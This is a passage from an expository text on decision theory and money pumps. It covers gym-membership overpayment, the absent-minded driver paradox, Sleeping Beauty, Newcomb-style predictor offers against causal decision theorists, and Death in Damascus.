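The monthly contract costs more per month because it lets people leave at any time, yet monthly members were more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. About 40% of annual members renewed, and after adjusting for age, sex and other differences, DellaVigna and Malmendier found that monthly members were 6.6 percentage points more likely to stay. At 26 months, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

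They also surveyed 48 people in a California shopping mall who belonged to or used a health club. These people expected to go 9.5 times on average in the following month, while the New England members actually went 4.17 times. This is weak evidence of misprediction, since the forecasts and the visits come from different people. Exel Magazine's *Gym Vig* (2018) covers a later trial that gives more direct evidence. Researchers randomly divided 836 new members of a private gym into four groups. One group received $30 however often they went, and the other three received payments that depended on attendance. The new members had said they planned to go three times a week. Without an incentive, they went about twice in the first week and about once a week by the end of the second month. Paying members to attend did little to change their habits.

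### Explanations that do not assume misprediction

People might choose a flat fee because they dislike paying for each visit or having uncertain bills, or because membership makes them feel virtuous. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the sums are too small for the uncertainty to matter much. None of these motives explains why monthly members stay longer than annual ones, since annual membership should offer the same benefits.

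Sales pressure is harder to dismiss. The clubs earned more from flat fees than they would have from passes, so their staff had a reason to recommend the flat fee and perhaps not to mention the pass. DellaVigna and Malmendier checked a group that had certainly heard about paying per visit, because their health insurer had negotiated a price of $6. Those who chose the monthly contract anyway paid $10.31 a visit. Lack of information therefore doesn't explain this group's overpayment, but persuasion might, and DellaVigna and Malmendier consider it a plausible explanation for some of their findings.

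Members may also have forgotten to cancel, but that does not explain why they overpaid while they were still attending, and someone who knew they were forgetful would be wary of a contract that renews automatically. Fading interest could explain the falling attendance and slow cancellations if members joined when they were unusually keen on exercise, but it does not explain why they overpaid from the start.

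A sophisticated person might choose the monthly contract on purpose. Once they have paid the fee, another visit costs nothing, whereas with the pass it costs $10. If they know they will be reluctant to go, it could be worth paying extra to avoid a charge at each visit. On this account, $17 a visit is partly the price of a commitment, and nobody has exploited them.

This works less well for the cancellations. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long different people would take to cancel if cancelling saved them $1 a day and the effort cost them about $15, varying somewhat from day to day. A sophisticated person with a beta of 0.8 would take about five days, and even one with a beta of 0.5 would take less than 15. A naive person with a beta of 0.7 would take more than 60 days on average, with about a 20% chance of taking over 120, which is close to what the members did.

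In this calculation, random variation in the effort of cancelling limits how much the gym can collect. If the effort never changed, the naive agent would never cancel, but on some days cancelling is easy enough that even a naive agent does it. Suppose the agent in the earlier example had a 1 in 60 chance each day of finding cancelling effortless. It would still put the job off on all other days, but it would pay $118 on average instead of paying forever. DellaVigna and Malmendier likewise note that a naive agent's delay in their model gets shorter as the effort varies more.

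They favor explanations in which people expect to go more often and cancel sooner than they do. But this need not involve present bias, because people with steady preferences could produce the same records if they were wrong about how efficiently they would get things done.

### The gym as a pumper

A monthly membership works much like the prepaid contract that Sawin's pumper sells. Someone who expects to go 9.5 times a month, and values each visit at the $10 it would cost with a pass, thinks the membership is worth $95, so paying $75 seems like a good deal. If they go 4.36 times, they get visits worth about $44 and lose about $31. If the membership renews automatically, someone who realizes the mistake still has to cancel, which is a task with no deadline that they can always put off until tomorrow.

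A member who mispredicts in this way fits the definition of a money-pumped agent, because each payment is acceptable to the member at the time and the total loss is avoidable. The loss is smaller than the professor's in one respect, because gym members get some exercise, while she got nothing for her $60. Like the painter's losses on prepaid contracts, it shows a mistake in beliefs rather than in preferences.

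Gustafsson would also ask whether the pumper knew something the agent did not. A club with thousands of records can predict a new member's attendance better than the member can, so the losses in the first few months are partly due to the club's better information. But the members who stayed paid even more per visit in months 7 to 12, at $22.56, although by then they had half a year of their own visits to judge from. Their later losses, like those of the painter who keeps buying prepaid contracts, are harder to blame on what the seller knows.

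The annual contract shows how much of the loss depends on members having to act to stop paying. Unsubsidized annual members also overpaid in their first year, paying $15.22 a visit. But their contracts expired unless they renewed them, and those who renewed went more often. Over their whole membership, annual members who had joined by September 1997 paid on average about $1 less than they would have with ten-visit passes.

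## A driver who cannot tell one junction from the next

The present-biased gym member could cancel at random, but following a calendar worked at least as well. A random rule can beat every deterministic one if the agent cannot tell one occasion from another. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his midnight drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second junction. Leaving at the first takes him into a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both means a night in a motel, worth 1. The junctions look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all of this in the bar.

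### One rule for two junctions

Under a deterministic rule, the driver has to do the same thing at both junctions, so he can't get home. If the rule is to leave, he leaves at the first junction and gets 0, and if it is to continue, he ends up at the motel and gets 1.

Suppose instead that he continues with probability p at each junction, independently. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². Tossing a coin at each junction gives him 1.25. The best choice is p = 2/3, which gives him 4/3. Out of nine trips, he then gets home on two on average, reaches the motel on four, and leaves too early on three.

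Randomness helps because the driver can then follow one rule and still act differently at two junctions he cannot tell apart. A single coin toss in the bar would not help, because he would then do the same thing at both junctions and never get home. Piccione and Rubinstein call a decision problem absentminded if the agent can pass through two points on the same path that it cannot tell apart. They give a proof, dating back to John Isbell in 1957, that in finite problems without absentmindedness, some deterministic plan does at least as well as any random one.

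A commenter under Wei Dai's LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* took the case as a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that one can improve any randomized algorithm by making it deterministic. The instructions "continue, leave" would beat the random rule, but the driver could use them only if he remembered how many he had already followed.

### Second thoughts at the junction

Suppose the driver cannot randomize and has decided in the bar to continue. When he reaches a junction, he knows his plan takes him through both, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving now is worth 2 on average, and continuing is worth 1, so he wants to leave. But if he reasons this way at every junction, he would have left at the first one. He must therefore be at the first junction now, and he should continue.

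This differs from present bias, because the driver wants the same things at the junction as he did in the bar. He also hasn't learned anything unexpected, since he knew he would reach a junction.

Randomizing does not remove the difficulty. If he follows the best plan, then in every three trips he reaches the first junction three times and the second junction twice, on average. When he finds himself at a junction, he therefore gives a probability of 0.6 to its being the first. Suppose he now reconsiders p, both for this junction and for any later one. If he is at the first junction, a new p is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Overall it is worth

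0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to the plan. He therefore wants to continue half as often as he planned. But if he does this at every junction, he gets only 1 on average, the same as if he had never randomized.

His belief about where he is would also be out of date. A driver who continues a third of the time is at the first junction with probability 3/4, and if he believes that, he will want to change p again, to 1/2. Piccione and Rubinstein identify p = 4/9 as the only plan the driver would not want to change on the road. It is worth about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the best plan.

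The driver would have no reason to abandon the best plan if he were sure that he was at the first junction. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a proposal of this kind by Joseph Halpern in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their answer to several replies. One might defend it by saying that a driver who wants to change his plan would have done so at the first opportunity, so he must be at the first junction. They object that if he can learn where he is from wanting to change the plan, he should also learn something from not wanting to.

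### Choosing only for the junction one is at

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that the case contains any inconsistency. Their main claim is that a driver at one junction controls only what he does there, so he should take his behavior at the other junction as given, while knowing that he will reason the same way at both.

Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction. Leaving now gets him 0 if he is at the first junction and 4 if he is at the second, which averages 0.4 × 4, or 1.6. Continuing from the second junction gets him 1. Continuing from the first takes him to the second, where he will leave a third of the time and get 4, and otherwise get 1, for an average of 2. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. He would strictly prefer to leave if he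 expected to continue more often than this, and strictly prefer to continue if he expected to do so less often.

Piccione and Rubinstein had proved a general version of this result in their original paper, and they credit discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson with helping to shape it. The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether the driver may think of himself as choosing for the next junction too. Aumann, Hart and Perry think he cannot control what he does at another junction and can coordinate his two choices only before he sets out. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why he should regard a change of mind as a one-off when he will face identical circumstances at the next junction. They find both assumptions plausible and see no reason to accept only one.

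*A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (Gilboa, 1997) avoids the question by redescribing the problem so that no path leads through the same decision point twice. The driver becomes two agents, each equally likely to act first. If both agents must behave alike, their only equilibrium is the best plan. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out that without that requirement the agents have another equilibrium, in which one always leaves and the other always continues. This gives them an average payoff of 2, which the real driver cannot achieve because he would have to know which agent he was.

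The driver could also ignore the question of where he is, recall or recalculate the plan he made in the bar, and follow it. Wei Dai asks why Aumann, Hart and Perry did not recommend this. Piccione and Rubinstein call committing to the best plan the obvious norm, although they remain unsure how to resolve the conflict at the junction.

One of Wei Dai's commenters showed that a calculation at the junction can easily go wrong even if the driver's beliefs always match his choice of p. If he assigns probability 1/(1 + p) to being at the first junction, his expected payoff is (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. The numerator is twice the expected payoff of a trip, because every trip that pays anything passes both junctions, so its payoff is counted twice. The denominator is the average number of junctions he reaches per trip. The formula therefore averages the payoff over junctions,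 but the driver wants to maximize the average over trips.

### Whether a bookmaker could profit

The payoff the driver gives up when he departs from his plan does not go to anyone, so a pumper has to sell him something to profit. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars, and a sealed device drives the car and continues with probability 2/3 at each junction. At every junction, the pumper charges 10 cents to lower that probability to 1/3 for the rest of the trip. The driver thinks this will raise his expected payoff from $1.60 to $1.80, so he pays. If he always accepts, he pays about 13 cents a trip on average, and his expected payoff before fees falls from $1.33 to $1.

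Piccione and Rubinstein describe a similar test without the fee. A program calculates the rational strategy, and at the junction the driver can either follow its answer or replace the program with one that always continues with some other fixed probability. If the program has calculated the best plan, and the driver believes he followed its answer at any earlier junction, some of these replacements will seem better to him.

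The driver pays for the reset because he misjudges his own procedure. He values the reset as if he had refused it at any earlier junction, although he would have had the same reason to accept it there. If he assumed that he accepts it everywhere else, he would refuse it now, so he wants to break whichever rule he expects to follow, like the gym member with a fixed rule. Under that assumption, refusing at the first junction would be worth about $2 and accepting about $1, and at the second junction the device would already be set to 1/3.

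A driver who foresees that he will settle on p = 4/9 can also lose a little money, because in the bar he would pay up to 15 cents for a device that carries out the best plan. A driver who reasons as Aumann, Hart and Perry recommend can carry out that plan without paying.

A pumper seems to have a bigger opportunity because the driver's valuation of the trip changes. Adam Grove and Halpern observed that he values the best plan at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 on the road, where he would refuse to sell it for 4/3. A pumper could buy the right to the trip's payoff for $1.40 in the bar and sell it back at the first junction for $1.50. The driver would lose 10 cents however the trip ended.

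But this pump works only if the driver does not know that the offer comes at the first junction alone, so the pumper is using information the driver lacks. If the driver knew this, he could infer from the offer that he was at the first junction. He could then continue there, leave at the second, and get home every time.

If the pumper makes the same offer at every junction, the driver's higher valuation is correct. In Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a car leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two identical junctions. Its passenger can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start, the chance of this is 1/4, so he refuses. At a junction, he thinks it 2/3 likely that he is at the first, which makes the chance 1/3, so he buys. Half the time he ends up with one losing ticket, a quarter of the time with two losing tickets, and a quarter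 of the time with two winning ones. He gains $5 a trip on average because he buys the second ticket only if the car has passed the first junction, when the chance of winning is 1/2.

The agent could also form these beliefs by keeping the original probability of each trip and dividing it equally among the junctions on it, instead of counting how often he reaches each junction. Piccione and Rubinstein show that this exposes him to what they call a sort of "money pump". Suppose chance decides, with equal probability, whether he reaches a decision point once or twice. At each visit, he thinks it 50% likely that this is his only one, so he accepts a bookmaker's bet that pays him $1.10 if it is and costs him $1 if it is not. When there are two visits, he takes the bet twice and loses $2, so on average he loses 45 cents.

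This example has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers wake someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between awakenings. Each time she wakes, she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. "Thirders" count awakenings and answer 1/3, while "halfers" keep the coin's original probability of 1/2.

*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) explains Rachael Briggs's finding that one well-known Dutch book against halfers works only if the halfer treats her choice on the other awakening as independent of her present one. A halfer who expects to choose the same way both times would see that the bet above either wins her $1.10 or costs her $2, and would refuse it. Such reasoners are still not safe in general. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) presents a Dutch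 book against people who treat their present choice as evidence about their others.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves a more general result for problems in which the payoffs of separate choices add up, as in ordinary betting. A thirder who considers only what her present choice will cause always maximizes her total expected payout, while a halfer who reasons the same way sometimes does not. The driver's payoffs do not add up in this way, because what he gains by leaving at the second junction depends on his having continued at the first.

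### Ways of reasoning that recover the best plan

Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver judges an action only by what it will cause, as causal decision theory recommends. He also gives each junction a probability in proportion to how often he expects to be there, which generalizes the thirder's rule. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies when this combination selects the plan that was best in advance.

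The argument starts from an earlier theorem about problems in which the agent, or an exact copy of it, makes every choice. An agent that reasons in this way will be content with a plan if and only if no small shift of probability towards any action would raise the plan's expected payoff, as calculated in advance. The best plan always meets this condition, because otherwise a small shift would improve it. The driver's expected payoff, 4p − 3p², has slope 4 − 6p. When p is below 2/3, a small shift towards continuing would raise the payoff, and when p is above 2/3, a small shift towards leaving would raise it, so he is content only with the best plan, p = 2/3.

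In other problems, the agent may also stick with a bad plan. Suppose leaving at the first junction paid 1, leaving at the second paid 0, and never leaving paid 3. A driver who expected to leave at every junction would have no reason to continue, because he would expect to leave at the next one and get 0. He would get 1 when he could have had 3. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the plans that pass the test include the worst one available. Their result therefore shows that causal reasoning permits the best plan, but the agent may still have to choose that plan in advance.

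The result depends on the thirder's beliefs. If the driver instead divides the probability of each trip among its junctions, then under the best plan he assigns a probability of 2/3 to being at the first. Leaving is then worth about 1.33 and continuing about 1.67, so he departs from the plan. He sticks to a plan only if it has him continue with a probability of about 0.74, and that plan is worth slightly less than the best one. But he can still arrive at the best plan if he compares whole plans instead of single actions. Grove and Halpern found that, with these beliefs, a plan can be worth the same at a junction as it was in the bar.

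Cooper and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where other parts of the world depend on the agent's plan without copying it exactly. For example, a drug might make someone choose at random one time in five but otherwise reason as usual. They count the drugged person as 0.8 of a copy when calculating where the agent might be. If the dependence is smooth enough to have a slope everywhere, the best plan again passes the test. This covers some predictors, whereas LessWrong's page on the *absent minded driver dilemma* notes that only poor memory links the driver's choices.

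The method can fail when a tiny change in the agent's plan can cause a sudden jump in what others do. In some of these cases, causal reasoning forbids the best plan whatever the agent reasonably believes about its location. The theorem also requires a separate random draw for each choice.

The agent must also be able to randomize. A driver whose only plans are to always leave or always continue is content with neither. If he expects to continue at the other junction, he prefers to leave now, and if he expects to leave there, he prefers to continue. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that a driver can always randomize, and they think the paradox is strongest when he cannot.

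### Forgetting the date and ignoring it

The house painter who keeps putting off the job knows whether it is day 5 or day 6, and so could follow a rule such as "paint on day 5". The painter's procedure ignores the date because the reason to wait is the same every day. The driver cannot follow a rule such as "leave at the second junction", because he cannot tell which junction he has reached.

A reminder would therefore help the driver but not the painter, who already has a calendar. If the driver could stick a note on the dashboard after the first junction, he would get home every time, so the note would be worth up to 2.67 to him. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such aids by assumption.

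A painter that chooses to treat every day alike puts itself in the driver's position, and a random rule can help it for the same reason. Randomness likewise helped the agent whose reward grew by $1 a step, although that agent could have counted the steps instead.

Piccione and Rubinstein add that the driver's problem need not be a loss of memory. He might picture every junction perfectly and still be unable to work out that he is at the seventeenth. Such a driver is closer to an agent with logical uncertainty, but a painter that wrongly expects to work tomorrow is mistaken about what its rule will prescribe, whereas the driver can know exactly what his rule prescribes at every junction and be uncertain only about which one he has reached.

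## A buyer whose choices the seller can predict

The absent-minded driver can know exactly what his rule prescribes without knowing where he is. A buyer who knows where he is and what is for sale can still lose money because the seller is good at predicting his choices. Decision theorists disagree about how he should take the seller's predictions into account, and under one leading theory he should accept an offer on which he loses money on average.

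The disagreement goes back to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor who is usually right shows someone two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the person would take both. She filled the boxes before the person started to choose.

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges each action by what the action would cause. Nothing the person does now can change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether it is full or empty, so a causal theorist takes both, however accurate the predictor is. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges each action by how well it could expect to do given that it took that action. Taking only the opaque box is good evidence that it is full. Neal (2026) calculates in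 *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that evidential reasoning favors taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an evidential agent as maximizing E(V | a), the expected value given that it does a, and a causal agent as maximizing E(V | do(a)). To calculate the latter, the causal agent imagines setting its action to a, works out what that would cause, and leaves its other beliefs unchanged, including those about what someone predicted yesterday.

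Causal theorists usually leave Newcomb's problem with only $1,000, but they can say that the million was never available to them. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which a causal theorist gives up money that he could keep by walking away.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer can pay $1 for one of two closed boxes, or buy nothing. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right, and he cannot make his choice unpredictable to her by randomizing.

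If he buys a box, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3. The seller therefore pays out 75 cents on average for each dollar she takes. He loses the other 25 cents, and would lose nothing if he didn't buy.

A causal theorist buys anyway. Let p₀ be his probability that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, and p₁ and p₂ his probabilities that she predicted he would take the first or the second box. Each box is full unless she predicted he would take it, so the first is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, because p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. At least one of the boxes is therefore at least 50% likely to be full, which makes it worth $1.50 or more to him, and it costs $1.

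*How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?*, an online discussion of the paper, explains why the buyer doesn't use the lower figure of 75 cents, which is the expected content of a box given that he takes it. Taking a box cannot affect what is in it, so a causal theorist uses his estimate from before he takes his own choice into account. Once he has paid, he treats his choice as evidence and agrees with the seller that his box is worth 75 cents.

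The buyer also cannot settle on a choice by predicting what he will do. If he expects to buy one box, he thinks the other is probably full and prefers it. If he expects to buy nothing, he thinks both are probably full and wants to buy one. The gym member with a fixed rule had the same difficulty.

The seller can profit with much less accuracy. If she is right only 55% of the time, she can use $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer then values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, while the seller pays out an average of 0.45 × $2.10, or 94.5 cents, for each dollar she takes. Any accuracy above 50% is enough if she chooses the amount carefully. Oesterheld and Conitzer think most people are at least this predictable. They mention a program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people online and had won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

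One could object that the seller wins because she knows something the buyer does not, an advantage Gustafsson would not allow. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this objection by having someone else make the prediction and fill the boxes. If the seller never looks inside, she knows no more about the contents than the buyer does, and she makes the same profit.

### Paying to avoid tomorrow's offer

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer might win $2. The seller could make his loss certain by letting him return the box for a small fee once he regrets buying it. But if the buyer foresaw that he would return the box, he might not buy it. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore put the extra choice before the offer.

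The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her 20 cents. He knows all the rules, but he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

On Monday he correctly foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday, although he may not know which one. He cannot control that choice yet, so he treats it like any other future event and expects to lose 25 cents on it. Paying 20 cents is better, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing on Monday and buying nothing on Tuesday.

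This buyer pays 20 cents on Monday because he foresees that he will not refuse the boxes on Tuesday, so foresight does not protect him. If he had wrongly believed that he would refuse them, he would have kept the 20 cents and then lost 25 cents on average on Tuesday. The present-biased agent who paid $2 to avoid a tempting offer was in a similar position, but that agent's preferences were going to change, whereas this buyer wants as much money as possible on both days.

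Causal theorists accept that their advice can change over time. In Newcomb's problem, causal reasoning favors paying to commit to taking one box before the predictor has examined someone, because the commitment would affect her prediction. Afterwards it favors taking both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this explanation but point out that it does not apply to their case. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer has no more influence over it on Monday than on Tuesday. He judges Tuesday's purchase differently on the two days only because it is a future choice on Monday and a present one on Tuesday.

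They say his mistake is what he does on Tuesday. An evidential theorist would also pay the 20 cents if she knew that she would reason causally on Tuesday. A seller who expects the buyer to buy a box would prefer that he not pay on Monday, because she makes more from selling him the box.

### Changing the theory

A causal theorist could reply that the theory isn't designed for agents whom others can predict, so the offer is not a fair test of it. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that many decision theorists will want to give this reply, because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists use to show what is distinctive about their view.

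On Tuesday, the buyer could instead follow the plan he would have committed himself to on Monday. Refusing both offers is better than paying 20 cents, so he would avoid the certain loss. But this does not help if the boxes are the only offer and he has no earlier decision to make. It is also unclear how this would work if his wife made Monday's decision. If they share a bank account and she reasons as he does, she will pay the 20 cents to stop him buying a box.

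A more cautious buyer might consider two sets of probabilities, one on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second is, and judge each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. He would then buy nothing, although he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, by Solomon, appeals to risk aversion to defend causal theorists in a closely related case and in a two-stage version of it. Solomon does not think risk aversion is a complete answer, and regards it as an open problem how causal theorists should respond when the only difficulty is that their choices are unstable.

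An evidential theorist refuses both the boxes and Monday's deal, but a different predictor can take money from her. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a homeowner who has heard a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An always honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts what she would do if he wrote to her. He sends her a letter only if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and will not pay. When the letter arrives, paying is evidence that she has no termites, so an evidential theorist pays. A causal theorist keeps the $1,000 because paying has no effect on the termites.

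Yudkowsky and Soares favor functional decision theory. An agent following it chooses as though it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or accurately models that procedure. Such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's model of it would give the same answer. It does not pay for the letter, because the presence of termites does not depend on a model of it. Oesterheld and Conitzer think an agent following a theory of this kind would also refuse to buy a box in their offer. But the theory is less complete than its rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is not yet a formal account of how an agent could work out which facts depend on its procedure in this way.

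### A coin the seller cannot predict

The buyer could keep causal decision theory and become harder to predict. Suppose he tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two boxes to buy. If the seller cannot predict the toss and has filled one box, the buyer finds the $3 half the time. His box is then worth $1.50 on average, so he gains an average of 50 cents at the seller's expense. If she has filled both boxes because she expected him to buy nothing, he gains $2.

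The coin doesn't have to be exactly fair. Suppose the seller knows how likely the buyer is to take each box but not which he will take, and she fills the one he is less likely to take. If he takes that box a third of the time, he finds $3 a third of the time and breaks even. If he takes it only 20% of the time, he loses 40 cents on average. Enough randomness protects the buyer here, although randomness exposed the agent to loss in Clippy's trades with the painting tools.

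Causal reasoning gives the buyer little incentive to toss the coin, though. If he thinks the first box is 60% likely to be full and the second 40%, the first seems worth $1.80 and a box chosen by coin toss only $1.50. If he thinks they are equally likely to be full, tossing the coin is no better than choosing either box. He might then toss it, but he might instead break the tie alphabetically, which the seller could predict.

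Some causal theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it must still look best to an agent who knows they will make it. Taking the first box, taking the second box and buying nothing all fail this test. Tossing a fair coin passes, because a buyer who knows he will toss it has no reason to think either box is more likely to be full.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends a similar view that doesn't involve a coin. He thinks an option must maximize expected utility at the moment of choice, so the buyer should remain undecided between the two boxes and buying nothing. If the predictor cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, so he should refuse to pay the 20 cents on Monday. He then does better than an evidential theorist, who buys nothing and so gains nothing.

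Schwarz thinks that if the predictor can foresee how the buyer's deliberation will end, no choice is stable, not even remaining undecided. He sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box would then be right. He is more sympathetic to the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. On that view, someone who expects to buy a box on Tuesday should pay the 20 cents, and Schwarz is not sure how bad that would be.

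He finds a case by Dmitri Gallow more puzzling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C, or C for A. A reliable predictor has foreseen both choices. If she predicted that the agent would end up with B, she put nothing in B, $100 in C and a debt of $100 in A, and she followed the same pattern for the other boxes. Suppose the agent has taken A. If it expects to swap, it thinks A contains the debt and B is empty. If it expects to keep A, it thinks A is empty and B contains $100. Either way, swapping seems to be worth $100. A causal theorist therefore swaps every time and, if the predictor is right, pays $60 for an empty box.

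Remaining undecided about the swap would not help the agent, because swapping looks better whatever it expects to do. Being unpredictable earlier would help, because if the predictor could not foresee which box the agent would take first, all three would be worth the same on average and no swap would be worth $60. When the predictor can foresee this, Schwarz defends the causal theorist much as he would in Newcomb's problem, by arguing that the setup favors evidential theorists. The predictor puts a debt in the box that she expects a causal theorist to take first, but leaves an evidential theorist's box empty.

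### Refusing to buy a coin from certain death

Allan Gibbard and William Harper popularized a story among decision theorists in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, having known he would be there. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts people perfectly, survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000. They think the man should stay in Damascus, because he will die wherever he goes and staying saves him $1,000.

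A causal theorist who expects to stay thinks Death will be in Damascus, so he wants to flee, but if he expects to flee, he wants to stay. The philosopher James Joyce recommends that he adjust his beliefs until the two options seem equally good. Suppose he gives a probability of q to staying, and therefore also to Death's being in Damascus. Staying then seems to be worth 1,000,000(1 − q) dollars and fleeing 1,000,000q − 1,000. Both seem to be worth $499,500 when q is 50.05%.

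Yudkowsky and Soares offer to sell him a coin for $1 whose result even Death cannot predict. Letting it decide where he goes would give him a real 50% chance of surviving, which is worth $499,500 after the average cost of travel. He refuses to pay the dollar because he already values staying and fleeing at $499,500 each. If his beliefs have not yet reached that balance and he thinks he is 70% likely to stay, he acts as if fleeing gave him a 70% chance of survival, so the coin looks even worse. In both cases he refuses the coin even though he knows that Death will find him without it.

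They add that one could turn such an agent into a money pump, but don't describe how. A page called *Death in Damascus* sketches a scheme that makes 99 cents by selling the agent a ticket for $1 and buying it back for one cent. The ticket pays $10 if the agent survives. While choosing, the agent acts as if it had about a 50% chance of survival, so the ticket seems worth about $5. Once it has chosen, it realizes that Death will be waiting and that the ticket is worthless, so it accepts a cent for it. *Dutch-Booking CDT* describes a general version, in which the agent bets as it makes a decision and again immediately afterwards, before learning anything new.

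But a man who foresaw that he would sell the ticket for a cent would not pay a dollar for it, so the ticket works as a money pump only if he does not foresee the second trade. Oesterheld and Conitzer faced the same difficulty when they considered letting their buyer return his box, but their Monday fee works even on a buyer who foresees everything he will do.

In a 2014 paper, Arif Ahmed described a similar case, in which someone can pay a small fee to let such a coin decide where to go. *Dicing with death*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, explains why a causal theorist sees no benefit in paying. If he is completely undecided, he is 50% confident that he would survive if he stayed, and equally confident that he would survive if he left. He can add that Death's plans are already fixed, so one of the two cities is safe, and tossing a coin makes neither safer. Lu (2018) also defends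 causal decision theory against Ahmed's case in *On Dicing with Death*, and notes that the case, like many other alleged counterexamples, involves an adversary with fantastic powers of prediction.

Schwarz also replies to Yudkowsky and Soares more generally that people who choose irrationally can still end up richer. In Newcomb's problem, he thinks it rational to take both boxes even though nearly everyone who takes only one leaves with a million dollars. This reply is less convincing in Damascus. A causal theorist who takes both boxes can say that he never had a chance of getting the million, but the man in Damascus is offered the coin and turns down a 50% chance of survival to save a dollar.

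### Ways to defeat a random choice

A predictor may foresee that someone will toss a coin but not how it will land. In an endnote to his 1969 paper, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the person chooses at random. Neal considers this unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty whenever the person's reasoning involves logarithms.

A seller who wants to make money has a motive to leave both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. If he then tosses a coin to choose which box to buy, he loses the whole dollar he paid. But a causal theorist might avoid this loss. If he thinks she probably predicted a toss, he thinks both boxes are probably empty and buys nothing.

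Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suggest that the seller watch the buyer and empty the boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing it would now cause him to lose money, so, as a causal theorist, he doesn't do it. He picks a box without the coin and loses 25 cents on average, as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that detecting a random choice is less realistic than predicting a non-random one.

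Tossing a coin also fails if the predictor has a copy of the coin. Cooper and colleagues consider a version of the offer in which the predictor simulates the buyer to see which box he takes. If the simulated buyer takes neither, she picks a box at random and puts the $3 in it. If the real and simulated buyers can randomize independently, the best plan is for both to choose a box at random. With the same prices as before, they choose different boxes half the time, and the real buyer gains 50 cents on average.

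Now suppose both buyers have to use the same random numbers. The simulated buyer then always chooses the same box as the real one, so any box the real buyer chooses is empty. The best plan is to buy nothing. But causal reasoning still recommends a purchase, because whatever the real buyer believes about the simulation, he thinks at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full. This holds even if he thinks he might be the simulated buyer, as long as he also thinks he might be the real one. Cooper and colleagues' general result that causal reasoning can permit the best plan does not apply here, because it requires a separate random draw for each choice.

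Suppose the buyer chooses with a pseudorandom number, which looks random but comes from a fixed calculation. For example, he takes the first box if the trillionth decimal digit of pi is even and the second if it is odd. He has not worked out the digit, so he thinks he is equally likely to take either box. A seller who knows the rule and has calculated the digit can leave the box the buyer will take empty and keep the buyer's whole dollar. The buyer's logical uncertainty about his own choice doesn't protect him unless the seller is uncertain about it too.

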